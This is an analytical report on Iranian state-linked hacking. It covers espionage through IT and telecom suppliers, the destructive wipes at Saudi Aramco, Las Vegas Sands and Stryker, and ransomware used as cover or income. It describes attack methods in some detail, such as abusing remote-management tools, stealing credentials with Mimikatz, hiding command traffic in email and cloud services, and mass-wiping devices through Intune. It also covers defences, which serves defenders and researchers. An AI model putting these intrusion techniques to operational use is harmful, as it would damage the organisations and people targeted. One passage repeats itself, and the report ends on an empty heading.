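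## Espionage through telecoms and IT suppliers

A password stolen from a managed service provider can give access to dozens of clients, whereas each one Mabna stole gave access to a single university. The provider usually holds administrator accounts in its clients' networks and runs software that can install programs on their computers. Its files may also include diagrams of each client's network and the names of the people who maintain it.

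Microsoft's *Iranian targeting of IT sector on the rise* (2021) reports that in July 2021 a group that Microsoft judged to be based in Iran stole passwords from an Israeli company that supplied business-management software. Over the next two months the group broke into at least a dozen other organisations, and Microsoft concluded that the group had used the supplier's passwords and access against at least four of them. At one of the four, a law firm, the hackers used an account that the supplier managed. At another, a defence company, they signed in to an email account that the company had given the supplier in its own Microsoft system.

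That September, a second Iranian group got into email accounts at a Bahraini IT company that worked for the government, and still had access in October. Microsoft thought the government clients were probably the real target.

### What a telecom operator's records reveal

Spies may be more interested in a telecom operator's records than in its access to its many clients. To bill its customers and run its network, an operator records who called or texted whom, when, for how long and through which mast. A phone also signals nearby masts when nobody is using it, so the operator can locate it to within a few hundred metres in a city and a few kilometres in the countryside.

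With a few months of these records, an intelligence officer can see where a phone is at night and during working hours, which usually identifies its owner's home and employer. Two phones that keep moving between the same masts at the same times probably belong to people travelling together. The records can also show whom a journalist called before a story appeared.

Removing names from phone location records does little to protect anyone. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four times and places were enough to single out 95 per cent of people in 15 months of location records for 1.5 million phone users. Encrypted messaging apps keep most contacts out of an operator's records, but they don't hide the phone's location.

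Telecom operators also deliver the login codes that many websites send by text. A hacker with deep enough access to an operator's network could read a code in transit, without tricking the target into typing it on a fake login page.

Unit 42 found that on 6 January 2026 MuddyWater, the MOIS espionage group, attacked a major telecom operator in Turkmenistan, which borders Iran. The attack is good evidence that the group was interested in the operator, but it doesn't show that the hackers reached any call records.

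### From a trusted email to a client's network

MuddyWater's recent intrusions often begin with an email from a real account that the group has taken over. Unit 42 counted more than 15 such attacks in about a year. In August 2025 the group emailed foreign ministries from a mailbox at Oman's foreign ministry. One lure was an invitation to a seminar on peace after that summer's war between Israel and Iran. In the attack on the Turkmen operator, staff received "New Cybersecurity Guidelines" from one of the company's own addresses. The mail system trusted the message because it came from a logged-in internal user, and did not run it through the spam filter.

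The hackers then use the email to persuade somebody to install a program. ESET, a Slovak security company, investigated a case at an Israeli manufacturer in early 2025. The link in the email led to an installer for Syncro, a commercial remote-management tool that IT departments use to repair computers. Whoever controls the Syncro account can run commands, copy files and install software on the computer, which makes the tool a ready-made substitute for malware. The hackers then installed a second tool, PDQ, probably so that they could return if somebody removed the first.

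Next they collected passwords with a version of Mimikatz, a well-known program that extracts them from Windows. They had disguised it as certificate files. ESET believes that Lyceum, a subgroup of OilRig, probably used these passwords to get in and take over the operation. Part of MuddyWater's role may therefore be to supply other Iranian groups with access. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, records that the group shares or sells what it learns about victims' networks. ESET judged that the joint operation attracted a lot of attention from defenders and achieved little.

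The manufacturer was a target in its own right. The best recent evidence of hackers moving from a supplier to its client is Check Point Research's *Cavern Manticore* (2026), which describes an MOIS-linked group whose methods overlap with those of MuddyWater and Lyceum. In several intrusions in Israel, the hackers broke into one IT provider and then a second before reaching the organisation they wanted. They used remote-management software already running on the victims' networks and sent out malware disguised as an update. Some remote connections did not allow copying or file transfers, so the hackers sometimes got documents out through the remote-printing feature.

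### Why defenders miss it

Each of these steps looks like ordinary IT work. Syncro is a legitimate product, so antivirus software is unlikely to block it. The client sees its supplier's usual account log in with the right password and can't tell that somebody has broken into the supplier. The activity looks to the supplier like one of its technicians working on a client's computer. Neither company can detect the intrusion from its own records alone, and the two rarely compare records before something goes wrong.

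ThreatRoundup's *Volant Manticore* (2026) recommends that companies list the remote-management tools they use and raise an alarm when any other appears. This would probably have caught Syncro at a company that used a different tool, but it would not have caught hackers who took over a tool the company had already approved, as in the Cavern Manticore cases. To guard against such hackers, a client can switch on the supplier's account only while there is a job to do, and let it reach only the machines that need the work. This delays repairs when something breaks.

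ESET says MuddyWater repeats its usual methods so often that defenders can detect and block it fairly easily. Group-IB, another security company, found that the group had greatly reduced its broad campaigns with remote-management tools in favour of targeted phishing and its own malware. The group may have changed its approach because defenders had learned to look for those tools. Custom malware is less likely to trigger an alarm the first time it is used, but once a researcher publishes a description of it, other companies can search for it.

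### OilRig's long stays and borrowed mail servers

OilRig, another MOIS group, has been active since at least 2014 and is known for staying in networks for a long time. In 2023 Symantec reported that the group had spent eight months, from February to September, inside a Middle Eastern government's network. The hackers stole files and passwords, and on one computer they installed a program that monitored mail arriving at the government's own server. They sent the program commands by email and it emailed back the results, so monitoring the network for connections to suspicious servers would not have revealed this traffic.

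Lyceum has a similar method that relies on commercial cloud services. ESET attributes several programs to it. They generally sign in from the victim's computer to a storage or email account that the hackers control, check it for a file or draft message containing instructions, and leave stolen material there. The computer therefore contacts only a service such as Microsoft's, never a server that the hackers run. The company can't block that service without stopping the work of the many employees who use it all day.

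OilRig also uses its victims' mail systems to send out stolen data and reach new victims. In 2024 the security company Trend Micro described attacks on governments in the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere in the Gulf, in which the group sent stolen passwords out as email attachments through the governments' own servers. In 2018 Palo Alto Networks found OilRig phishing a technology services provider and a government body in the same Middle Eastern country. The emails came from a government agency there, whose accounts the group had probably taken over, so the recipients had good reason to trust them and blocking the address would have cut off a real government office. OilRig has kept to this general approach despite the leak of a set of its tools in 2019.

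### What the counts measure

The best-known figures on Iranian attacks on IT companies date from 2021. Between January and mid-November that year, Microsoft sent more than 1,600 warnings about Iranian hackers to over 40 IT companies, up from 48 warnings in all of 2020. Iran's share of Microsoft's warnings to IT companies about state hackers rose from 2.5 per cent to between 10 and 13 per cent within a year.

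Most of that rise came from India. Between mid-August and late September, Microsoft sent 1,788 warnings about Iranian hackers to Indian customers, about 80 per cent of them to IT companies. If both totals count the same kind of warning, those roughly 1,430 warnings to IT companies make up almost nine-tenths of the year's figure. Microsoft saw no political dispute that would explain a sudden interest in India and inferred that the hackers wanted the Indian companies' foreign clients. This is plausible, but it is an inference from the choice of targets. Microsoft also warned customers whom hackers had targeted without success, and one company could receive dozens of warnings, so 1,600 warnings could mean far fewer break-ins.

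Several later counts cover only MuddyWater's victims. ESET lists 18 organisations that the group attacked between September 2024 and March 2025, 17 in Israel and one in Egypt. Two were technology companies and three were universities. Symantec's *Seedworm* (another name for MuddyWater) reports at least nine affected organisations in nine countries in the first quarter of 2026. These numbers are much smaller than Microsoft's, which count warnings rather than organisations. They can't show whether Iran attacks suppliers more often than it did in 2021, but the Israeli cases in which hackers went through two providers in a row suggest that some groups have become better at attacking suppliers.

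### MuddyWater's campaigns of 2026

MuddyWater was already inside several North American networks when the war began, including one belonging to a software company with operations in Israel. SC Media's *Iranian APT group MuddyWater targets multiple US companies* adds that this company supplies the defence and aerospace industry, which makes it a likely route to other targets. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the hackers tried to copy the company's data to a commercial cloud-storage service, though it is unclear whether they succeeded. At an American airport and a non-profit, the group's malware came from servers belonging to Backblaze, an American backup company.

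In the same months the group spent a week inside the network of a large South Korean electronics manufacturer. WatchGuard, a security company that summarised Symantec's findings, dates the intrusion to 20–27 February. The hackers used a genuine program from the security software company SentinelOne to load their malware, and sent the stolen data out through a public file-transfer service. The group also targeted a financial-services provider in Latin America, and WatchGuard thinks it was interested in the provider's access to customers.

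Unit 42 found that the group attacked one energy and marine-services company in the Middle East four times between August 2025 and February 2026. The hackers sent engineers a progress report about undersea pipelines and sent the finance department a spreadsheet of payments. One person received an Air Arabia booking with a passenger name and route so specific that the hackers had probably stolen the details earlier. But the booking was a Word document, an odd format for an airline ticket, which might have made a careful reader suspicious.

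Unit 42 also watched one of the group's operators by deliberately infecting a test computer. After about 12 hours of inactivity, at around five in the afternoon in Tehran, somebody began typing commands by hand to see who used the computer and what was on the desktop. The operator also sent a command that the malware didn't recognise, perhaps by mistake. If a person has to look through each infected machine, staff time probably limits how many victims the group can exploit at once.

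### Volant Manticore

On 24 November 2026 Check Point described a new group, Volant Manticore, which had been active since about September 2025. Its main targets were telecom companies, airlines and critical infrastructure in Cyprus, according to The Hacker News' *Iran-Aligned Volant Manticore Uses IPFS-Based KuboShell Backdoor in Espionage Campaigns* (2026). As far as Check Point knew, Iranian groups had not previously made Cyprus a sustained target. The island has close security and energy ties with Israel and is a base for Western military activity in the region.

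One lure was the CV of "Athena Marinou", a tourism professional whose photograph and identity the group had created with AI. A link to her full CV led to KuboShell, a backdoor that gets its commands from a public file-sharing network. The likely target was a Cypriot airline that specialises in flights to Israel. The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian hackers target Israel-linked aviation, Saudi hospitals using AI* reports that Check Point did not establish whether the hackers got in. The airline's passenger lists, combined with a Cypriot telecom operator's records, could show where travellers to Israel went on the island and whom they called.

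After KuboShell, the group installs Homa, a reworked version of MuddyC2Go, MuddyWater's tool for controlling infected computers. Like MuddyWater, it also uses commercial remote-management tools. Check Point thinks the group consists of former MuddyWater operators who broke away, possibly around 2023. ThreatRoundup reports that Check Point has high confidence that the group is Iranian, but only medium confidence that it came from MuddyWater and that it has, or once had, links to the MOIS. That caution seems right, because a capable programmer could have rebuilt MuddyC2Go from captured copies. The group's separate servers and unusual interest in Cyprus fit a breakaway group, but also a new team inside the ministry or a contractor that had worked with MuddyWater.

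In September 2026 the group abruptly switched to Saudi targets, particularly healthcare organisations, as fighting between Saudi Arabia and the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, intensified. It emailed invitations to a seminar on AI in healthcare, some from a real account at a private Saudi hospital. One version of the attachment installed KuboShell, and another installed a commercial remote-management tool. Check Point considered the emails rushed and poorly targeted compared with the group's work in Cyprus, which suggests that somebody ordered the change at short notice.

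## Data destruction at Saudi Aramco, Las Vegas Sands and Stryker

The administrator access that Iranian groups use to spy on a supplier's clients would also let them erase the clients' computers. Iran's best-known destructive attacks hit the state oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, the casino operator Las Vegas Sands in 2014 and the American medical equipment maker Stryker in 2026. The hackers used wipers, malware that erases data, against Aramco and Sands, but at Stryker they apparently sent the erase command through the service the company used to manage its laptops and phones.

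### What a wiper does to a disk

Deleting a file normally removes only its entry in the disk's index. The contents stay on the disk until the computer reuses the space, so a recovery program can often restore them. A wiper overwrites the contents with other data, leaving nothing to recover.

Overwriting a whole one-terabyte disk at 100 megabytes a second takes almost three hours, and somebody may unplug the computer before it finishes. Many wipers therefore overwrite only part of each file, then the disk's index of files and the small area that the computer reads when it starts up. The computer will not start again until somebody reinstalls its software. The disk still works, but the files are lost unless the owner has a copy somewhere else.

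Such a program is not hard to write, but running it on one laptop destroys only that laptop. To destroy thousands of computers at once, hackers need an account that can run programs on all of them, such as an IT administrator's. They can often use the same account to switch off security software and delete backups. Hackers therefore spend most of the attack looking for the right login, and the wiping may take only minutes or hours.

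Recovery takes weeks even when the backups survive. The company has to find out how the hackers got in and remove them, or the hackers can wipe the restored machines too. It also has to rebuild the servers that check passwords, because little else works without them. Technicians then have to restore the individual computers. If 30,000 machines take half an hour each, 100 technicians working ten hours a day will need 15 days. Staff also have to enter the orders they took on paper during the outage.

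### Saudi Aramco and Shamoon

The wiper at Aramco started on the morning of 15 August 2012, during Ramadan, when most employees were on holiday. According to CNNMoney's *The inside story of the biggest hack in history* (2015), screens flickered, files disappeared and some computers shut down. Researchers named the program Shamoon, after a word in its code. It overwrote files with part of a picture of a burning American flag. It also stole passwords and stopped the machines from restarting, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Saudi Aramco and RasGas* describes.

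Estimates of the number of computers damaged range from 30,000 to 55,000. Aramco's chief executive, Khalid Al-Falih, put the number at about 30,000, or 75 per cent of the company's machines, according to TechWell's *Middle East Oil Companies Defend against Malware Attacks* (2012). Chris Kubecka, a consultant whom Aramco hired after the attack, told CNNMoney it was 35,000. Tofino Security's *Shamoon Malware and SCADA Security* gives 55,000, but if Al-Falih's figures were right, Aramco had only about 40,000 computers.

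It is unclear how the hackers got in. Kubecka said that an IT technician clicked on a link in a scam email in mid-2012. CCDCOE's *Shamoon (2012)*, from a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, states instead that an insider with privileged access released the wiper. A Saudi official denied that any employee or contractor took part, according to Al Defaiya's *Cyber Attack Damaged 30,000 Saudi Aramco Computers* (2012). Hackers using a technician's stolen login would look like an insider in the company's records, which may be why an insider was blamed.

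Aramco's oil production stayed at 9.5 million barrels a day, according to company records that CNNMoney saw. Drilling and pumping were automated, and the wells and pumps ran on networks separate from the office computers. *Targeted Attack Against Aramco Was Aimed to Stop Oil Production* (Gueta, 2012) reports that an Aramco vice president said the attackers had wanted to stop the flow of oil and gas. If so, Shamoon was poorly suited to that goal, because it destroyed office computers that the wells didn't need.

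Selling the oil was harder. Technicians had disconnected every office from the internet to contain the wiper, so the company had no email, and its office phones didn't work either. Staff wrote reports on typewriters and faxed contracts a page at a time. Aramco couldn't take payment, so it turned away domestic tank trucks. After 17 days, it began giving them oil for free to keep Saudi Arabia supplied.

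Aramco said on 27 August, 12 days after the attack, that it had restored its main internal network. Kubecka said full recovery took five months. Both could be right if the company reconnected its core network quickly and then spent months securing its offices abroad, which it had hired Kubecka to do. Aramco also had a reason to reassure its customers. It did not respond when CNNMoney asked it to confirm her account. She said company representatives flew to factories in Southeast Asia and bought 50,000 hard drives. A wiper leaves drives usable, so Aramco probably replaced them because swapping a drive is quicker than cleaning it and because the old drives were evidence.

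A group calling itself the Cutting Sword of Justice claimed the attack as a protest against the Saudi royal family. American officials blamed Iran without publishing specific evidence. The NSA's leaked 2013 memo is stronger support for their view, because the agency wrote it for its director and not to persuade the public. Less than two weeks after the Aramco attack, suspected state hackers knocked the Qatari gas company RasGas offline.

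Shamoon returned in November 2016 and January 2017, when it hit Saudi government bodies and companies. This time it showed a photograph of Alan Kurdi, the Syrian boy who drowned in 2015. Symantec found that the new version contained passwords the attackers had apparently stolen from the victims beforehand. Unit 42 found one copy that also contained logins for a virtual desktop system, where a company could have used stored copies of its desktops to recover. In December 2018 another version hit Saipem, an Italian oil-services company that works for Aramco, and damaged 300 to 400 servers and up to 100 personal computers. The evidence that Iran was behind these later waves is mostly circumstantial and rests on the reused code and the choice of Saudi targets.

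### Las Vegas Sands

In October 2013 Sheldon Adelson, the chief executive and largest shareholder of Las Vegas Sands, spoke about Iran on a panel at Yeshiva University in New York. He suggested that the United States explode a nuclear weapon in the Iranian desert as a warning and threaten to drop the next one on Tehran. A recording spread online. Less than four months later, hackers erased most of his company's servers in Las Vegas.

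The hackers got in through a smaller casino in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, which Nextgov's *Sands Casino Corporate Systems Eviscerated by Iranians* (2014) summarises. By January 2014 the hackers were trying to guess passwords for the system the casino's employees used to work remotely, with software that tried up to several thousand combinations a minute. Such attempts are common, so the staff were not very worried, but they added a second login step to the accounts under attack. This seems to have worked, because the hackers went looking for another way in.

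On 1 February the hackers found a weakness in a web development server, which the casino used to test web pages before publishing them. Companies often protect test servers less carefully than their public websites because customers never see them. This server was connected to the casino's internal network, where the hackers ran Mimikatz, the password-extracting program that MuddyWater later used in Israel. They could soon read almost every file at Bethlehem.

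The hackers still had no access to the Las Vegas network. A senior systems engineer from headquarters had recently visited Bethlehem and logged in there. Windows computers can keep traces of logins, which Mimikatz collects. By 9 February the hackers had the engineer's login, which also worked on the main company's servers. The engineer had not fallen for a phishing email or done anything careless by the standards of the time. An administrator account that worked only at headquarters, or only from one protected computer, would have confined the hackers to the Pennsylvania network.

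The wiper was about 150 lines of Visual Basic, a simple programming language. It erased a computer's data and restarted the machine, because Windows protects some files while it is running. The hackers released it on 10 February, according to Tablet, nine days after they broke into the test server. It ruined thousands of servers, desktops and laptops, including about three-quarters of the company's servers in Las Vegas. Security staff then saw signs that the hackers had downloaded, or were about to download, large numbers of documents, including credit checks on big gamblers. Sands disconnected the whole company from the internet.

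Hotel guests could still open their doors and the lifts still ran, because the hackers never reached an important IBM mainframe. Nextgov reports that the slot machines worked, whereas the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattacks pose growing threat to U.S., intelligence chief says* (2015) reports that the attack froze the servers behind the slot machines and the loyalty programme. Perhaps customers could play but the company could not record what they spent or award points. Office staff lost their email and computers for days.

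The commonly cited cost of the Sands attack, more than $40 million, was an estimate of what recovering the data and building new systems could cost. Sands told regulators soon after the attack that it could not estimate its loss. The company had just reported a yearly profit of $2.31 billion, so it could afford $40 million.

### Whether the Iranian state directed the Sands attack

Sands hired investigators from Dell SecureWorks, a security company, who concluded that hacker activists had carried out the attack to punish Adelson for his remarks, according to Reuters' *Las Vegas Sands' network hit by destructive malware in Feb* (2014). The hackers also presented themselves as activists, defacing the company's websites in the name of an "Anti WMD Team" that condemned the promotion of weapons of mass destruction. They did not try to steal money from the casino company, so they are unlikely to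 have been ordinary criminals. A private group could also have carried out the attack, since it required only a free password tool, a short program and a few weeks.

James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee in February 2015 that 2014 had seen the first destructive cyberattacks on American soil by "nation state entities" (Clapper, 2015, *Opening Statement to Worldwide Threat Assessment Hearing*). His first example was "the Iranian attack against the Las Vegas Sands Casino Corporation", so he was attributing the attack to the Iranian state, not just to people in Iran. He did not explain the basis for this attribution.

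Clapper's statement should count for more than the investigators' conclusion. SecureWorks had the damaged computers and the logs, which are good evidence of how the hackers moved and what they wanted people to think about their motive, but which rarely show who gave the order. Intelligence agencies can intercept conversations, as the NSA did when Iranian hackers attacked American banks. The accusation was also awkward for the US government, which was then holding nuclear negotiations with Iran.

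The activist name is weak evidence against state direction, because Iranian hackers had also claimed the Aramco and bank attacks under invented names. Both explanations may be partly true. A few patriotic hackers could have chosen Adelson themselves and then got approval or money from an official, which would fit Iran's habit of working through contractors. Overall, state direction is likely, but the public evidence doesn't show which service was responsible or how much it controlled.

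### Stryker

Stryker employs 56,000 people and makes joint replacements, hospital beds and defibrillators. It also supplies the US military under a contract worth up to $450 million, according to Zero Day's *Iranian Hacktivists Strike Medical Device Maker Stryker in "Severe" Attack*. Early on 11 March 2026, employees in several countries found that their laptops and phones had reset. Handala, the persona of Iran's intelligence ministry, claimed the attack and called it partly a response to the American bombing of a girls' school on the first day of the war. The Justice Department quotes a second justification from Handala, cyberattacks on Iran's allies. Nobody has shown that the hackers confused the company with the US Army's Stryker armoured vehicle, which another company makes.

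The hackers reportedly used Microsoft Intune, a cloud service that lets IT departments install software on employees' devices, enforce security settings and erase lost laptops and phones. According to SOCRadar, a security company, reports suggest that the hackers took over one administrator account, used it to create another with the highest level of access, and then sent the erase command to almost every device. A source told the news site BleepingComputer that nearly 80,000 devices were erased between 5 and 8 a.m. UTC, the middle of the night at Stryker's headquarters in Michigan.

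Stryker has not publicly confirmed this sequence. The best official support for it is an 18 March alert from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), to which Microsoft and Stryker contributed. The alert cites the Stryker attack, warns about the misuse of legitimate device-management software, and advises companies to secure Intune in particular.

Nobody has established how the hackers got the first administrator account. Alon Gal of Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen passwords, found logins for Stryker administrators in data collected by infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords from infected computers. Gal wrote in a LinkedIn post, which SecurityWeek reported, that Handala had "likely just used" such passwords. He inferred this from their availability, but most were months or years old, and Stryker may have changed them long before the attack. The hackers may instead have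 used phishing, which Unit 42 has linked to other recent Handala operations.

This is an inference from available passwords, which Stryker may have changed long before the attack. Unit 42 has linked other recent Handala operations to phishing, which is another possible way in.

Stryker's account changed as it investigated. Its *Customer Updates* (2026) at first reported no sign of malware, but on 23 March the company disclosed that the hackers had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity, though the file could not spread. According to a filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, the disruption went beyond the company's Microsoft systems. The Justice Department calls the incident a "destructive malware attack", but neither it nor Stryker has publicly described a wiper, so the Intune explanation remains better supported.

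Handala claimed to have hit more than 200,000 servers, computers and phones and to have stolen 50 terabytes of data. Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, confirmed that the attack wiped 40,000 laptops, MedTech Dive reported. The figure of nearly 80,000 devices is compatible with Lobo's if the rest were mostly phones and other equipment, but Handala's device count is two and a half times as high. Handala published some stolen files, according to The Record, but nobody has confirmed that it took 50 terabytes.

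Some of the phones belonged to employees, who had enrolled them in Intune to read work email. One person in Australia wrote on Reddit that colleagues had lost all their personal data. Employees who received login codes on those phones were also locked out of other accounts.

Stryker's ordering, manufacturing and shipping stopped or slowed for weeks. Its medical devices kept working because they did not depend on the company's internal network, but hospitals had to reschedule some operations that needed implants made for a particular patient. Most manufacturing was running again by late March. In a filing on 9 April, four weeks after the attack, Stryker said its manufacturing network was fully operational, according to MassDevice.

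Stryker has given no total cost for the attack. Its first-quarter sales grew by 2.6 per cent to $6 billion, after growth of at least 10 per cent in every quarter of 2025. One analyst calculated that sales, excluding acquisitions and currency changes, were about $317 million below forecasts. The eventual loss of sales may be smaller, because hospitals could place many of the delayed orders later, and Stryker kept its full-year forecast. The $317 million does not include what the company spent on repairs.

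### The three attacks compared

| | Saudi Aramco | Las Vegas Sands | Stryker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping began | 15 August 2012 | 10 February 2014 | 11 March 2026 |
| Likely trigger | Wiper attack on Iran's oil industry | Adelson's remarks | War with the United States and Israel |
| Entry | Phishing email or insider (disputed) | Web development server | Unknown; perhaps an old stolen password |
| Time inside before wiping | Perhaps one or two months | Nine days | Unknown |
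| Scale | About 30,000–35,000 computers | Thousands of computers; three-quarters of Las Vegas servers | 40,000 laptops; reportedly nearly 80,000 devices in all |
| Recovery | 12 days (main network) to five months | Days for email; full recovery time unclear | About four weeks |
| Cost | No reliable figure | Estimated at over $40 million | Sales about $317 million below forecasts; no total |

The Sands and Stryker costs are not comparable, because the Sands figure covers repairs and the Stryker figure covers sales. How long the hackers were inside a network is more useful to a defender. Sands staff had noticed the password guessing in January, but after the break-in they had only nine days to find the hackers.

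All three companies kept their most important equipment running because the hackers' stolen accounts could not reach it. Aramco's wells were on isolated networks, Sands' mainframe survived, and Stryker ran several of its hospital products on Amazon's and Google's clouds, separate from its Microsoft systems. The office work around the equipment was not protected. Aramco could not take payment for the oil it pumped, and Stryker's factories stood idle even though its devices were safe.

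### From wipers to a company's own tools

Using Intune at Stryker instead of writing a wiper did not save the hackers much work, because the Sands wiper was only 150 lines long and the hard part of both attacks was getting an administrator's login. The two methods differ more in how far the destruction reaches and how easily a company can detect it.

Shamoon had to copy itself from one computer to another across an office network, so Aramco could slow it down by unplugging cables. Antivirus companies could also study the program and update their software to block it. An erase command from Intune contains no malicious program for antivirus software to find. It comes from Microsoft's cloud, so it reaches any enrolled device with an internet connection, including an employee's phone at home, even if headquarters is disconnected.

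The defences are also different. CISA recommends requiring a second administrator to approve any command to wipe a device, so that a hacker can't do it with one stolen account. A hacker who can create new administrators might approve his own request, which is presumably why CISA wants the same approval for changes to administrators' roles. It also recommends logins that resist phishing, such as hardware keys. A limit on wipes per hour would help too, since a company that loses a few laptops a day has no need to erase 400 devices a minute. For employees' own phones, companies can choose settings that remove only the work data.

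These measures protect only the management service. Iran still uses ordinary wipers, as the United Arab Emirates reported during the war, and a hacker with an administrator's login can run one without using Intune. Companies still need backups that their everyday administrator accounts cannot delete.

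## Ransomware as a disguise and as a source of income

Some Iranian hackers leave a ransom note after stealing or destroying data, so that a state attack looks like ordinary crime. Others want the money, and some of them also spy for the government. Victims need to know which kind of attacker they face, because paying is more likely to help when the attacker wants money.

### How investigators recognise pseudo-ransomware

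Ordinary ransomware encrypts files with random keys, then encrypts those keys so that only the gang can recover them. If the victim pays, the gang sends a program that unlocks the files. Most gangs also copy the files first and threaten to publish them on a leak site, which gives even victims with good backups a reason to pay. Gangs have some interest in keeping their word, since later victims won't pay a gang known to cheat.

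Attackers who only want to do damage don't need a way to restore the files, so investigators check whether the malware keeps a usable key. If it discards the key or overwrites the files, the ransom note's promise of recovery is false. This is the best technical evidence of pseudo-ransomware, but criminals can also make files unrecoverable by mistake. Infosecurity Magazine reported in April 2026 that a flaw in Vect, a criminal program, had turned it into a wiper.

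The attackers' behaviour can also indicate whether they want money. Extortionists negotiate, and they delay publishing stolen files while they might still be paid. Political slogans, silence after the demand, or publication regardless of payment suggest a different aim. No single sign is conclusive, because some criminals hold political views and many now threaten to publish stolen files without encrypting anything.

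Disguising an attack as ransomware lets a state deny responsibility and also gains it time. Rapid7's *Muddying the Tracks* (2026) points out that a company busy with a ransom demand may overlook the remote-access programs the hackers left behind. But the disguise only works if the attackers keep quiet about politics, and for several years most of Iran's front personas did not, because they wanted publicity.

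### Israeli targets from 2020 to 2023

In October 2020, hackers calling themselves Pay2Key began attacking Israeli companies through known software flaws, according to The Hacker News (2025). Check Point reported at the time that the hackers demanded seven to nine bitcoins, then worth about $110,000 to $140,000. That December they claimed to have broken into Habana Labs, an Israeli designer of AI processors that Intel had bought a year earlier, and published some of its internal files.

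Some victims paid, and Beazley Security's *Pay2Key Iranian-Linked Ransomware is Back, Back Again* (2026) says researchers traced ransoms to Excoino, an Iranian cryptocurrency exchange whose customers needed an Iranian national ID. The FBI nevertheless believes money was not the purpose. CISA's *Iran-based Cyber Actors Enabling Ransomware Attacks on US Organizations* (2024), which the FBI co-wrote, attributes the campaign to Pioneer Kitten and calls it an information operation meant to undermine the security of Israeli systems. The hackers announced their break-ins on social media and tagged the victims and news organisations. Criminals also use publicity to pressure victims, so the FBI's view probably rests partly on evidence it has not published.

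Agrius, an MOIS group, turned its wiper Apostle into ransomware. The security company SentinelOne reported in 2021 that the first version was meant to destroy data but had an error that stopped it from working properly. A later version encrypted files and demanded payment. KELA's *Beyond the Regime* (2026) treats Apostle as a prime example of sabotage disguised as extortion.

In March 2022 Agrius used a new wiper, Fantasy, which reused much of Apostle's code but did not pretend to be ransomware. ESET found that the group had spread it through an Israeli company that made software for the diamond trade, probably by abusing the company's updates. Fantasy reached diamond and jewellery businesses in South Africa and Hong Kong as well as companies in Israel. The attack lasted less than three hours, and ESET said its software had blocked the wiper on its customers' computers. The supplier sent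 out clean updates within hours. The supplier's customers could hardly have avoided the attack, since they are supposed to install updates.

From September 2021, a persona called Moses Staff encrypted Israeli companies' computers with a free disk-encryption tool and published their files with political messages, but did not ask for money. Leaked records later tied the persona to Charming Kitten. Check Point found that victims could sometimes recover the keys because the hackers had used the tool badly.

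In the best-known attack on a university, on 12 February 2023, hackers using the name DarkBit encrypted computers at the Technion, Israel's leading technical university. They demanded 80 bitcoins, then worth about $1.7 million, with a 30 per cent surcharge after 48 hours. The Technion disconnected its networks and postponed exams. In the ransom note, the hackers denounced Israel as an apartheid regime but also complained about the firing of skilled experts. Online, they warned technology companies to be careful about whom they fired. They may have wanted investigators to waste time looking for an angry former employee.

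Israel's National Cyber Directorate blamed MuddyWater within a month. In April 2023 Microsoft described an attack under the DarkBit name but did not identify the victim. MuddyWater apparently broke in and passed its access to a second group, which encrypted the victim's own machines and then used stolen administrator accounts to delete servers and storage from the victim's Microsoft cloud. A decryption key cannot restore deleted cloud storage, so the ransom demand is hard to believe.

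Profero, an Israeli company that handled a DarkBit case that year, said the hackers had not tried to negotiate. It recovered many of the files without the hackers' help. The ransomware generated its keys from a range small enough for Profero to search, and it encrypted only parts of the large files that hold virtual machines, leaving much of their contents readable.

### Albania in 2022

The attack on Albania's government is the best-documented case outside Israel, because the FBI, Microsoft and Mandiant all investigated it. According to the FBI and CISA, the hackers got in about 14 months before the attack through an unpatched flaw in a Microsoft document-sharing server. For roughly a year they read and copied government email. On 15 July 2022 they released a file-encrypting program, and when government staff began to respond, they released a wiper.

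The hackers attacked Albania because of the Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK), an exiled Iranian opposition group whose camp near the Albanian port of Durrës was due to host a conference a week later. In the ransom note, they asked why Albanians' taxes should benefit the "terrorists" of Durrës. Homeland Justice, an older persona of the group behind Handala, then claimed responsibility for the attack and published government documents for months.

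Microsoft found that several Iranian teams divided the work. One broke in and stole email, and another ran the encryption and the wiper. This makes it unlikely that a few hackers acted on their own. Microsoft also estimated that the destructive part of the attack affected less than 10 per cent of its customer's systems. The political effects were larger. The MEK's conference did not go ahead as planned, and in September Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran. Days later the hackers attacked the computers Albania uses at its borders.

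If the hackers wanted to hide Iran's role, they did it badly, because a criminal gang has no reason to care about the MEK. The encryption may have served mainly to cause confusion before the wiper ran, and the ransom note carried the hackers' message.

### How Pioneer Kitten sells access

Pioneer Kitten has a more ordinary use for ransomware. Most large gangs work as franchises, an arrangement called ransomware-as-a-service. The developers supply the program and the leak site, and partners known as affiliates carry out the attacks and keep most of the ransom. Affiliates need a way into companies, and Pioneer Kitten sells it to them. The 2024 advisory from CISA describes how the group gets and keeps this access:

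1. The hackers search the internet for firewalls and remote-working devices with a known flaw. They choose victims mainly by which devices they own, so a school is as likely to suffer as a bank.
2. They break into the device and record the passwords of people who log in through it.
3. They make sure they can return. They create new accounts, one of them named "John McCain", and install ordinary remote-support programs. On some devices they put their hidden access back immediately after the owner fixed the flaw.
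4. They use an administrator's password to take over the servers that control every account in the network. They turn off security software, and sometimes file a request with the victim's own security staff or contractor to have their tools approved.
5. They give a ransomware affiliate access in return for a percentage of the ransom.

The group used to sell network access on criminal marketplaces under the name Br0k3r. By 2024 it called itself "xplfinder" and had begun working directly with affiliates of three ransomware gangs, NoEscape, RansomHouse and ALPHV, helping them lock victims' networks and plan the extortion. The FBI believes the Iranians hid their location and nationality from these partners. Victims in the United States included schools, local governments, banks and hospitals, and the FBI judged that a "significant percentage" of the group's operations there were meant to prepare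 for ransomware attacks.

The advisory describes the business as it was in August 2024, when ALPHV had already shut down. But the method is not much out of date, because companies still leave such devices unpatched. Once the group has been inside, patching is not enough to keep it out, because it already has passwords and accounts of its own. The group also used victims' cloud accounts to attack others and to move stolen data. The FBI saw this happen at American universities and in the defence sector. A university may therefore be useful to the group even if there is little to extort from it.

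### The return of Pay2Key

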